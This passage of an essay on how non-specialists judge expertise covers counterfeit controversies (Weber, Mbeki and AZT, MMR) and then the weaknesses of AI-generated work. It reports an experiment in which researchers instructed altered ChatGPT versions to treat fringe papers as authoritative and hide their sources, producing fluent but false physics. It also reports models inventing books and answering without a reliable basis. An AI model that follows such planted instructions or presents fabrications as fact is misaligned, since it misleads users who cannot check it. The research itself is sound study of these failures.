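A published refutation can also mislead an outsider. Weinel (2008) describes an earlier example in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*. In 1984 Weber published calculations that made his bars far more sensitive than other physicists thought, and in 1989 he and an Italian group reported that bars in Maryland and Rome had responded to a star that exploded in 1987. Other physicists rejected the sensitivity claims at conferences but put almost none of their criticism in writing. Weber then began lobbying members of Congress against LIGO, arguing that his cheap bars could do the same job, and in 1992 Leonid Grishchuk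 published a rebuttal. The debate had been over for years by then, and Grishchuk was writing for Congress because his colleagues already agreed with him. But someone who read only the journals would have found a prediction, an apparent confirmation and a single reply, and might reasonably have concluded that a debate was just beginning.

An outsider can more easily tell whether a field takes a paper seriously once years have passed. By August 2015, Google Scholar listed eight citations of the 1996 paper. Three were by Collins, discussing how the field had treated it, one was by a journalist and one was by Weber's wife. When so few people follow up such a major claim in nineteen years, even an outsider can suspect that specialists did not believe it. But the outsider has to know how important the claim would have been if true, and a funder or minister can rarely wait nineteen years.

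### Testing arXiv's filters

Most physicists in this field post their papers on arXiv before peer review. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, developed software that flags doubtful submissions for human moderators. In *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2017) tested whether these filters could recognise papers that specialists no longer take seriously. They reasoned that if sophisticated software could not, a citizen reading the same papers probably could not either.

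The filters first compare a paper's technical vocabulary with that of the research communities that use arXiv, and flag papers that match none of them. Then, regardless of the paper's subject, they check how the author uses the most common words, which Ginsparg has found to be another sign of membership in a scientific community.

arXiv received 55,667 physics submissions in the year to July 2015, and its moderators rejected 537. Leaving out submissions that the software could not process, the filters had flagged 88 per cent of the rejected papers. This probably flatters them. arXiv generally posts unflagged papers without further review, so a bad paper that the filters missed had little chance of becoming one of the rejects.

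The filters would have flagged Clapham's paper, so Collins and Luis Reyes-Galindo, a sociologist who had trained as a physicist, each chose two technically competent papers that they believed specialists disregarded.

| Paper | Why specialists disregarded it | Result | Citations by August 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's 1996 paper | They had stopped believing his detections | Not flagged | 8 |
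| The 1989 report on the exploding star | The waves would have needed the energy of 2,400 Suns converted entirely | Not flagged as fringe, though moderators would have checked its subject category | 67 |
| A 2015 paper on the Casimir effect, a tiny force between metal surfaces | It went back to an argument that younger researchers had abandoned | Already on arXiv | 5 |
| A 1978 paper on the pressure that sound exerts | A referee said it belonged to a "silly polemic" | Not flagged | 93 |

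Reyes-Galindo knew about the 1978 paper because he and his co-authors had once cited it. The team's senior member, who had published on acoustics, approved the reference, which was widely cited and in a highly ranked journal. A referee closer to the subject told them that citing it might revive a foolish dispute, so they replaced it. Even a physicist who publishes in an area can therefore miss what its core members know.

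Four papers are a very small sample, and Collins and Reyes-Galindo picked them because they seemed likely to get through. Some of them may not belong in the test, since the verdict on the 1978 paper came from one referee, and some physicists still thought highly of the work on the Casimir effect. The test shows that a paper's wording can be normal even when its reputation isn't, but not how common such papers are.

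The filters also can't fully replace a careful reader, because they examine only a paper's language. A person can look up what happened after publication and notice that nobody pursued a sensational claim. Collins and colleagues expect that software that used more kinds of information would do better. But they found citation counts a poor guide on their own, because many sound papers are never cited and some discredited ones are cited hundreds of times.

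### Thabo Mbeki and AZT

By the time Mbeki turned against AZT, the evidence for giving it to pregnant women with HIV was strong. Trial results published in 1994 had shown that it reduced the risk of a mother passing the virus to her baby (by about half, according to Weinel). Other trials confirmed that it worked, and regulators in many countries approved it for this use. In late 1998, South Africa was about to open pilot sites in every province when the government shelved the plan. It cited cost and said the money would do more good if spent on education to prevent infection.

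The reason changed a year later. On 28 October 1999, Mbeki told the second chamber of parliament that, according to a large body of scientific literature, AZT was a danger to health, and he urged members to read this literature on the internet. He also said court cases against the drug were pending in three countries. According to *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies* (Weinel, 2009), the claim about court cases turned out to be wrong, and Mbeki did not repeat it in his public speeches.

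Mbeki's interest had begun with a manuscript by Anthony Brink, a lawyer who had taught himself about AZT. It consisted mostly of quotations from scientific papers on the drug's harmful effects, with Brink's often sarcastic comments. Brink told Weinel that he had not tried to include the benefits. Mbeki also seems to have used a website run by dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Journaids, a South African website, quotes a newspaper report that he had visited many other sites, including the World Health Organisation's. He briefly consulted some scientists at a South African medical university, but stayed in touch only with those who thought AZT too toxic.

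The best-known dissident was Peter Duesberg, an American molecular biologist. INGSA (2017), a network for government science advisers, describes Mbeki as a follower of Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS. Kary Mullis, who shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing a way to copy DNA, also doubted that HIV was the cause. Duesberg never won the prize, though some accounts call both men laureates. Weinel traces Mbeki's doubts about AZT to Brink and the dissidents' website, so Mullis may have mattered mainly as a famous name on their side. His prize was for a laboratory technique, so an outsider could not judge from it whether AIDS researchers still took the dissidents seriously. By the late 1990s, researchers had rejected the dissidents' theories so thoroughly that they no longer bothered to reply.

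In May 2000 Mbeki set up an advisory panel on AIDS. He told its members that he had worked through the scientific papers "with dictionaries all around me", and had phoned the health minister to ask what words meant. About 16 of the 33 members were dissidents. A South African scientist told Weinel that these were practically all the dissidents there were, while the other members were a small sample of the world's mainstream researchers. Anyone who judged the field by the panel would have thought researchers were evenly divided.

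Weinel says the controversy lasted until 2003, when courts forced the government to provide AZT to pregnant women. That November the cabinet released a wider plan to distribute antiretroviral drugs, and Mbeki's biographer Gumede reports that it cited their falling prices. Weinel quotes an estimate that the delay led to about 35,000 avoidable infections among babies between 2000 and 2005. Collins and colleagues mention a separate figure of 10,000 avoidable deaths.

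Collins thinks Mbeki could legitimately have refused the drug because of its cost or to avoid depending on Western companies, but not by presenting the refusal as a scientific judgement.

The case is weaker evidence about scientific papers than it first appears. Weinel searched hard for a peer-reviewed paper that clearly said the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits, and found only one, published the month after Mbeki's speech. None of the papers Brink used against giving AZT to pregnant women reached that conclusion. A patient reader who checked the papers' conclusions might have noticed this without ever meeting a researcher. Mbeki was badly misled by somebody else's selection from the literature. He still needed specialists to tell him what the selection had left out, but so would anyone who reads only one side's quotations.

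### How to recognise a counterfeit controversy

Weinel calls a scientific controversy inauthentic, or counterfeit, if the disagreement the public sees does not match any real uncertainty among the relevant experts. To explain how outsiders could identify one, he imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and announcing it to the press. Newspapers report it, worried citizens demand a ban, and scientists deny it. This creates plenty of public disagreement, but a government would be foolish to spend money on it.

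He proposes four tests, and a controversy that fails any one of them is counterfeit:

1. *Continuity with science.* The claim must fit in with existing science as far as possible, even if it would overturn some of it. In 2000 South Africa's health minister circulated a book chapter that blamed HIV on aliens, the Illuminati and the CIA, which fails.
2. *Expertise.* The person who starts the controversy must have relevant expertise, from training, practice or long contact with specialists. Weinel fails Mbeki on this test.
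3. *Constitutive work.* Somebody must have done research, or made similarly systematic observations, that support the claim.
4. *Explicit argument.* The relevant experts must still be arguing about it. Weber's claims about his bars had failed this test by 1992.

Weinel (2010), in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, calls the ability to make such judgements *sociological discrimination*. It uses explicit questions about how people behave, so it does not require membership of the field, unlike domain-specific discrimination.

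The test of expertise is the least convincing. A patient with no training might be the first to draw public attention to a real dispute among doctors. Weinel replies that Mbeki created a dispute rather than reporting one. That is true only because the specialists did not seriously disagree about the benefits, so the verdict on Mbeki depends on whether they were having an explicit argument. Weinel says that to find out, an outsider needs a systematic review or an expert who knows the field.

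Outsiders who use sociological discrimination therefore still rely on specialists, but they can ask them an easier question. A minister who cannot tell which toxicologist is right can still ask several whether the matter is in dispute. The minister has to choose a group that represents the field, which Mbeki's panel did not.

Brink, in *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, takes the word "inauthentic" to mean that AZT is incontestably safe. Weinel claimed only that specialists agreed the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Specialists can agree on a decision while disagreeing about how often a drug does harm.

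### The MMR vaccine

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a specialist in adult digestive diseases at a London hospital, suggested at a press conference that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. He and his colleagues had just published a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* on twelve children. The parents of eight said their child's behaviour had changed within two weeks of the injection. Other parents campaigned for separate vaccines, and some paid for them privately.

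Collins and Evans used these parents to show that caring about a question does not make someone an expert on it. A parent who sees a child change soon after an injection cannot tell how many children change at that age without the injection. To learn that, the parent needs figures on large numbers of children and some idea of which studies to trust.

Reading the paper would have helped more here than in Weber's case. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote in it that they had not proved a link between the vaccine and the condition they described. Weinel concluded from this, before *The Lancet* retracted the paper, that no research supported Wakefield's public claims. Collins and colleagues say that the most casual scrutiny would have exposed the problem, but that most journalists and members of the public did not manage even that. The paper had more than 2,000 citations by 2015, many times more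 than Weber's.

### The risk of missing an unknown Einstein

Specialists who ignore papers without studying them will sometimes ignore a good one. The physicists in Collins's survey knew this. One wrote of the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". Another accepted that Clapham might have seen something everyone else had missed, but thought it unlikely and said that finding out would take enormous effort. A third had about 800 papers waiting in a folder, all of which looked good enough to read.

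Physicists do not ignore every strange idea. Partly because of Weber's reputation, neutrino physicists examined one of his unorthodox theories before rejecting it. One of the senior theorists whom Collins surveyed kept considering attacks on relativity until the mid-1990s, decades after most physicists had stopped. An unknown author can expect much less patience, so the system favours people who already have a reputation. arXiv's filters also sometimes block credible ideas, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

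Outsiders have sometimes been right, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers were. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he could not identify a force strong enough to move them. They accepted a version of it only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor. Many had stopped discussing it in the meantime, so an attempt to revive it before the new evidence arrived could have failed Weinel's test of explicit argument and been classed as a counterfeit controversy. Weinel accepts this kind of risk because his tests concern what specialists currently dispute, and a claim that fails them may still turn out to be true.

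Nobody can say how often such losses happen. People remember Wegener because geologists eventually accepted his view. There is no list of the good papers that nobody revived, and few people remember the far larger number of rejected ideas that were wrong.

Collins argues that governments can decide without settling the science. He imagines Clapham choosing a policy for LIGO without knowing whether he would turn out to be himself or a mainstream physicist. Collins thinks even Clapham would then agree that his paper was not a good enough reason to change course. This argument is persuasive when the choice is whether to abandon a large project on one critic's word, but less so when checking the critic's claim would take few resources and ignoring it could lead to deaths.

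The filter has also shut out trained physicists. For long periods, most of the profession did not regard the foundations of quantum theory, the study of what the theory means, as respectable work. According to Collins and colleagues, physics journals discounted or wrongly dismissed David Bohm and others who pursued it. They cite the historian David Kaiser, who argues that work from this near-fringe later proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography. An outsider at the time would have had difficulty choosing which work to rescue, because some physicists in the same area were using quantum theory to explain the paranormal.

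## Which signs of competence AI-generated work removes

Several of the physicists who set Clapham's paper aside judged it partly by its author and its journal. An outsider who gets a proof, a program or a literature review from an AI system has no author to look into. Other signs, such as good technical prose, are still visible, but they no longer indicate competence as they used to.

### Fluency without the years

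Collins needed many years of conversation with gravitational-wave physicists to reach his level of technical fluency. Because such fluency usually takes people so long to acquire, it is evidence that they have spent time among specialists. Developers instead make a large language model fluent by training it on a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues, then adjusting it using people's ratings of its answers.

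Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains why training on internet text produces good prose but not reliable content. Nearly everyone whose writing is on the internet writes fluently, so a program trained on it learns to write fluently too, but these writers disagree about what is true. Collins thinks children first learn what truth is in a family that always calls things by the same names. Scientists establish new facts in small groups whose members trust one another and are careful about whom they admit. A model has neither experience. It starts with the kind of written material that people meet late in their schooling, and its developers try to correct the results afterwards.

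When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books he had supposedly written. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. The false entries looked as convincing as the true ones, and Collins could pick them out only because he knew what he had written.

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested how inaccurate a language model's answers can be while remaining fluent. They made two altered versions of ChatGPT without retraining the underlying model. For each version, two physicists chose ten papers from viXra, the alternative to arXiv. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine structure constant, a number in quantum physics that experiments can measure but no accepted theory predicts. Choosing the papers took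 about ten hours for each subject. The team told the altered versions to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

The physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the altered version scored between 0 and 2. The altered version's answers were as fluent and detailed as ordinary ChatGPT's, but they described the waves, for example, as oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum rather than ripples in spacetime.

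Collins and colleagues say that the non-physicists among them could not have told the difference without help. This is hard to believe of Collins on gravitational waves, and they did not test any lay readers. An outsider who suspected something could also have asked the ordinary version the same questions and seen that the answers conflicted, but nothing in the prose would have given them a reason to be suspicious.

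Fluency is becoming a weaker sign of competence in human work too, because scientists use the same systems to write. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) describes a shift towards denser vocabulary and simpler sentences, which may change what readers regard as polished and who can produce it. The shift could also make arXiv's filters less useful, since they partly rely on how authors use common words. However, good researchers who write poor English will find it easier to get a fair reading.

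### Career, reputation and stake

Three of the eight reasons for ignoring Clapham's paper concerned his name, his earlier articles and his achievements. A language model has no such career. It may have passed a professional examination, but that is weaker evidence of competence than a person's pass, because a person who passes has usually learned much else that the examination does not test. Collins finds it unsurprising that computers outdo people in law examinations, since they can process every legal precedent.

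A model also faces no consequences if its work is wrong. An engineer whose bridge falls down may never work again, and so has reason to be careful and to turn down work that is too difficult. In a 2026 paper, Collins, Thorne, Robert Evans and Paul Newbury argue that people learn from an early age to judge when evidence is good enough and when to admit that they are unsure. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) reports that they call this a "classroom sensibility". They think language models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis.

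Developers can train a model to express doubt. As with humility in experts, this would help outsiders only if the doubtful answers were wrong more often than the confident ones.

Everyday ways of judging people are of little use here either. A witness who is making something up may hesitate or change the story, but ChatGPT presented the invented books in the same way as the real ones. Evidence about interests still matters, but the relevant interests are now those of the company that built the system and whoever set it up. The people who made the altered versions of ChatGPT had decided in advance what it would say about gravitational waves, and a new user would not have known this.

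### One good answer and the next

Someone who can explain a hard problem can usually handle a slightly different version of it. Collins and Thorne argue that this does not hold for language models, and their main example is the Monty Hall problem. A game show host puts a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B.

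The contestant should switch. Box A had a one in three chance of containing the car, and the host has not changed that, because he could have revealed a goat wherever the car was. Box B therefore has a two in three chance.

In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. The contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still gave the usual argument for switching doors. A year or so later, language models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this happened because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online, or because developers had added the answer by hand.

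They then wrote a version that nobody had discussed. In it, a few survivors of the apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats, and the host opens box C and shows a goat. In late April 2025 they asked 20 language models whether the contestant should switch, and all 20 answers were to switch. Some answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only as a detail that made no difference.

Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people and asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and excluded two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all considered that survivors might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car. Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a two in three chance of containing one. One person suggested switching to box C, where the goat was already visible.

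Even counting all 14 replies, ten people raised the point and no model did. The comparison favours the people a little, because they had just read an explanation of the standard puzzle and may have been looking for the catch. The models' answer is also correct if the survivors want the car, and two of the ten people gave the chances as fifty-fifty, a mistake the models avoided. A person who gets the probability right has usually understood the situation too, but a model's correct calculation did not show that it had taken the situation into account.

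The 20 models' unanimous advice also illustrates Goldman's point about agreement. If they all learned the standard answer from much the same text, the other 19 opinions added little to the first. An outsider might still have taken their agreement as strong evidence, because the models came from several companies.

Collins and Thorne use the term *overshadowing* for when a model misses a change to a well-known problem because writing about the original is so dominant. Their examples come from Nikhil Anand, who tested OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shut in a box with a radioactive substance may be alive or dead. In Anand's version, the cat was already dead when it was put in the box, but the model still gave it a 50 per cent chance of being alive. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that could carry them both. The model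 answered with a series of trips back and forth, as in the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

All these models are now old, and Collins and Thorne expected newer ones to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication. Their success could not confirm the pair's explanation, because better reasoning would also let models solve the puzzle. A better test would give older and newer models new puzzles that the experimenters had kept private. If the newer models did better, published discussion of those puzzles could not be the reason.

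Collins once tried something like this informally. He gave ChatGPT a version of the problem that went back to opaque doors but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The result is some evidence against their account.

### Mistakes that only a specialist can see

Anyone can tell that an adviser is wrong to say a dead cat will come back to life. Outsiders can use crude mistakes like this to identify an incompetent adviser without knowing the subject. As AI developers eliminate such mistakes, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that outsiders cannot see.

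In one of their prompts, Collins and colleagues told a group of language models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses in orbit with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for a paper on the discovery. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected the pair at all, because the signal's frequency would be too low to match any in the bank of predicted signals that physicists use to work out the masses. A reader who knew neither fact would have received a plausible paper about an event that could not have happened.

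Collins wrote this prompt himself, so a fluent outsider may be able to write a useful trick prompt for an AI system in a field they cannot practise. Few outsiders, though, have had 45 years of contact with a field, as Collins has.

When a later version of an AI system no longer makes a known mistake, it is hard to tell what has changed. An anonymous referee told Collins that his 2024 paper was already out of date because a newer ChatGPT had not invented any books. Collins replied that the better answer might have been luck. The developers might also have added a check against lists of published books, which would not stop the system from inventing other things. He thought unpredictable fabrication was worse than predictable fabrication.

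The 2026 paper by Collins, Thorne, Evans and Newbury sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. Three kinds are failures of reflexivity, the habit of assessing one's own expertise before making a claim. Four arise in the models' dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The paper gives one example of each kind. An outsider could use the classification as a list of things to look for, but the examples don't show how often each kind of failure occurs or whether a particular answer contains one.

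### Does a language model have interactional expertise?

If interactional expertise is just fluency in a field's technical talk, language models seem to have a good deal of it. The separation principle seems to favour them too, and Collins writes that his approach to expertise is in one way "a friend of the latest developments of AI", because it gives language an important role. In the fringe-science test, the two physicists gave ordinary ChatGPT fairly high marks for written answers about settled knowledge, the kind Collins's own tests required.

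Collins and Thorne argue that the way models learn gives them no access to the conversations in which specialists discuss new ideas. New scientific ideas are first discussed in small groups, where most are abandoned. The rest appear in print later, when specialists largely agree about them. A model can therefore give the accepted view of an established subject, but it has little information about questions that specialists have yet to settle. It also lacks the knowledge that lets specialists ignore a fringe paper, except where someone has written that knowledge down.

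Collins and Thorne accept that this could change. They can imagine a model that listens to gravitational-wave physicists and learns from them as Collins did. They say the model would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and that Collins lacks one too. But nobody denies that Collins has interactional expertise on these grounds, so the same lack cannot be a reason to deny that the model has it. This lack does give us reason to doubt that either could judge new papers as a specialist does.

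They also think it would be dangerous to let models learn continually from speech. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, but nobody would control whose speech the models learned from.

This is partly a dispute about words. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss the wider disagreement between those who see human-like abilities in these systems and those who see shallow pattern matching. They trace it to much older disagreements about language and thought. Goddiksen's term "imitational expertise" avoids some of the difficulty because it concerns only the answers. Whatever else language models have, they clearly have imitational expertise on many subjects.

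An outsider can infer more from a person's fluency than from a model's. Someone who talked like Collins would probably also know which results the specialists doubted, whom to ask about them and which questions were out of date, because people learn all of this in the same conversations. A model's fluency doesn't come from those conversations, so the outsider has to check for each of these things separately.

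### Problems without a written answer

Collins and Thorne say that language models lack some of what specialists know. They even conclude that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer" and writing down more of what they know. But they accept that better design and training can improve models, which is hard to reconcile with "only". Unsolved problems are a good test of their conclusion because models have no written solutions to learn.

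The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, and AI systems have helped solve some of them. A new solution is hard to explain if models only repeat answers people have already written, but easier to explain if they combine methods people have written about. Mathematicians also use methods they learned from others, so the weaker claim that models only combine known methods does not clearly separate the models' intelligence from theirs.

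The blog post *faking versus making*, about Collins's 2006 test, suggests that mathematics may be a special case. Its author guesses that machines can get further in fields where people can reason from fixed axioms to results nobody has stated than in fields where authorities disagree and later work overturns earlier findings.

Collins and Thorne make a similar exception for *hypernormal* sciences, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so completely about assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. They say that any field where computers contribute new knowledge must be close to this state. The exception is reasonable, but it could make their claim impossible to refute. If they call a field hypernormal because a machine has succeeded in it, no success can count against them. They would have to say beforehand which fields qualify.

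Models can also learn from things other than human writing. Collins himself describes how a machine can become unbeatable at chess by playing millions of games against itself and noting which moves lead to victory. Models could learn mathematics in the same way, since a computer can check a proof.

Collins said in 2024 that he sees outside critics as a "red team". They claim that machines will never do something without a particular ability, so that everyone learns something when a machine does it. If he were proved wrong in this way, he would want to know how the machine had done it, which companies often keep secret.

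### Who already knew about the enzymes

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish that a result is new. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched DNA data for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent reported a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one unusual enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but nobody has shown what the new system does.

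Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, gives both accounts.

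| Point in dispute | Anthropic | Mestre |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier knowledge of the system | Knows of no published work that describes it | His group had known about it for years |
| The pattern beside the enzyme's gene | Regards this as Claude's key contribution | His group had found it more than a year earlier |
| Data from a 2022 experiment that supports the finding | Claude retrieved the data independently | His group had analysed the same data and told Claude |
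| Use of his conversations | Says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, and its biologists cannot see them | Cannot be sure, but thinks it important to raise the possibility |

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre says that "coincidences happen" and that people in the field are all doing more or less the same things. The records of what the agents did might settle whether Claude found the pattern independently.

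Even if Anthropic is right about everything in its column of the table, that doesn't settle whether the finding was new to the field. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the newspaper that he and others had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre for years. "Many of us know about these systems," he said. A 2023 patent filing covers the enzymes, and Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. But the group's work on the pattern was in drafts, messages and conversations. An outsider who had read every published paper on reverse transcriptases could reasonably have agreed with Anthropic that the system was new, because only someone who talked with the people working on it could have said otherwise.

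This supports Collins and Thorne's argument that specialists know things that have not been published. Their claim about where the intelligence lies depends on whether Mestre's drafts helped Claude find the pattern, which is still unknown. If they did not, Claude had no written account to copy. If they did, the discovery was partly Mestre's. The case also complicates their statement that nobody invites language models into specialists' discussions, since Mestre had been sharing his group's unpublished work with one for years. He has now decided to stop using Claude.

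When OpenAI researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical problem, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. This raised the same question of whose ideas were in the work, which readers could not tell even from a flawless proof.

### A record on similar tasks

A track record is still useful, because it depends on whether the work was right, whoever did it. AI systems are in one respect easier to judge by their record than people are. A hospital can give a system 200 old scans and compare its answers with what the patients turned out to have, but a juror cannot ask an expert witness to work through 200 old cases.

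The track record has to be that of the system the outsider will use. The altered versions of ChatGPT used the same model as the ordinary one, with ten papers and some instructions added, but scored far lower. An outsider therefore needs to know which version it is, what documents and instructions it has, and who supplied them. The answers to the test cases should also not be in the system's training text, because a high score may then only show that it can reproduce them.

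Someone also has to decide which tasks are similar enough for a record on one to predict performance on another. The 20 models that Collins and Thorne tested would have had an excellent record on the standard Monty Hall problem, but that record would have been a poor guide to how they handled the apocalypse version. A specialist is more likely than an outsider to know which small changes to a task make it a different one.

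## How well outsiders judge AI-generated work

An outsider who cannot find a suitable track record has to judge the work itself. Researchers have tested how well people do this with medical answers, research ideas, papers and proofs, but the judges were mostly lay people or members of the field. In the closest test of specialists from other fields, the specialists answered questions instead of judging answers.

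### Specialists outside their own fields

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts tried to make them "Google-proof", so that a search engine would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent excluding questions the experts later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent right, although they had full web access and took more than 30 minutes on average.

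Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The outsiders' 34 per cent is what someone would score by knowing 12 per cent of the answers and guessing the rest. To match the experts' 65 per cent, they would have to know 53 per cent. Capable people therefore gained very little from half an hour of searching. But the experts deliberately wrote questions that were hard to answer by searching, so the result does not show how often outsiders would fail on questions from ordinary work.

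These scores are no longer very useful for comparison with AI. When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. By the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI were both reporting scores above 90 per cent for their best models. The subset includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so it would be unfair to compare the models with those people. An outsider who asks a current model such a question will usually get a better answer than they would find in half an hour of searching, but will have little way of telling when it is wrong.

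Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. The judge can look up a reference or test a single step of an argument, and in Collins's eight-question test two social scientists seemed able to recognise good answers that people with their background could not write. But judging can also be harder. The wrong options in GPQA came with no arguments, while an AI system usually gives reasons for its answer, and these may persuade someone who would otherwise have stayed unsure. One of the four options in a GPQA question is also guaranteed to be right, whereas an AI system's research paper may not contain a right answer.

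### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested lay readers directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which NEJM AI published the following year as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56 per cent as highly accurate and 44 per cent as less accurate. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 answers by doctors. Every participant read ten questions with one answer to each.

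In the first experiment, participants had to say whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, participants judged the quality of the answers without knowing where they came from.

| Who wrote the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
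|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, highly accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The readers' approval was almost useless as a filter for accuracy. Of the 150 AI answers, 56 per cent were highly accurate. If people had read all of them and accepted them at the rates in the table, 58 per cent of the accepted answers would have been highly accurate.

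The readers look slightly better in the third experiment. Telling them that a doctor had written the answers made them trust the highly accurate AI answers more, but did not increase their trust in the less accurate ones. Perhaps they noticed something wrong with the weaker answers, though not enough to reject them.

The less accurate AI answers that lay readers trusted were probably better than the study suggests. An answer could fall into the less accurate group even if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth approved it. These physicians also seem to have known that they were rating AI answers. When Shekar and colleagues had three of them also rate doctors' answers, they rated the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who did not know the source of the answers found no significant difference.

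The doctors' answers were also hasty forum posts, some full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI answers. A patient who can question a doctor in person would have more information to judge by. GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer models make fewer medical mistakes, but the study gives no reason to think readers would be better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

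### What people choose to check

People usually judge AI work outside experiments, deciding for themselves which tasks to hand over and how closely to check the results. Chen and Leitch (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Expertise*, followed 14 master's students in human-computer interaction at an American university through surveys and hour-long interviews. Ten also supplied screenshots of their conversations with language models.

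The students trusted the models most where they could test the result. One said of coding that "you can see that it works", but did not trust the same model to explain difficult academic texts. This is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the householder's judgement of the tiles, because a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing.

The students also kept for themselves the work they thought central to their profession. Those with a background in art did their own creative work but let the models write code. Those who saw themselves as managers also left technical work to the models, and one described the model as "a development team of one". Programmers wanted to know that they could solve a problem alone before asking a model.

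This protects the students' skills, but it means they most readily delegate the work they know least about. Designers hand over code even though they are the least able to find faults in it, and the programmers who could find those faults prefer to write code without help. Chen and Leitch did not measure whether the students' judgements were right, so their study cannot show how much harm this does.

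Some international students read an answer in English and then asked for it in Chinese as a double-check. This is a good way to check that they understood the answer, but a much weaker way to check whether it is true, since a model that is wrong in one language may well be wrong in the other. The second answer is then like Goldman's follower, who repeats whatever the guru says.

### Ideas that looked better than they were

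Lay readers and students lack the knowledge that a field's own members have, but even that knowledge is not always enough. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) began with research proposals that experts had rated in an earlier study. Human researchers had written some of them, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the others. All were about ways to prompt language models, a topic chosen so that one person could carry out each project within three months. The experts had rated the AI ideas higher.

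Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to researchers who carried them out. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and could change the details of the experiments but not the central method. They wrote up the results as short papers, which 58 expert reviewers scored without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI. All the scores below are out of ten.

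| Quality | Human ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
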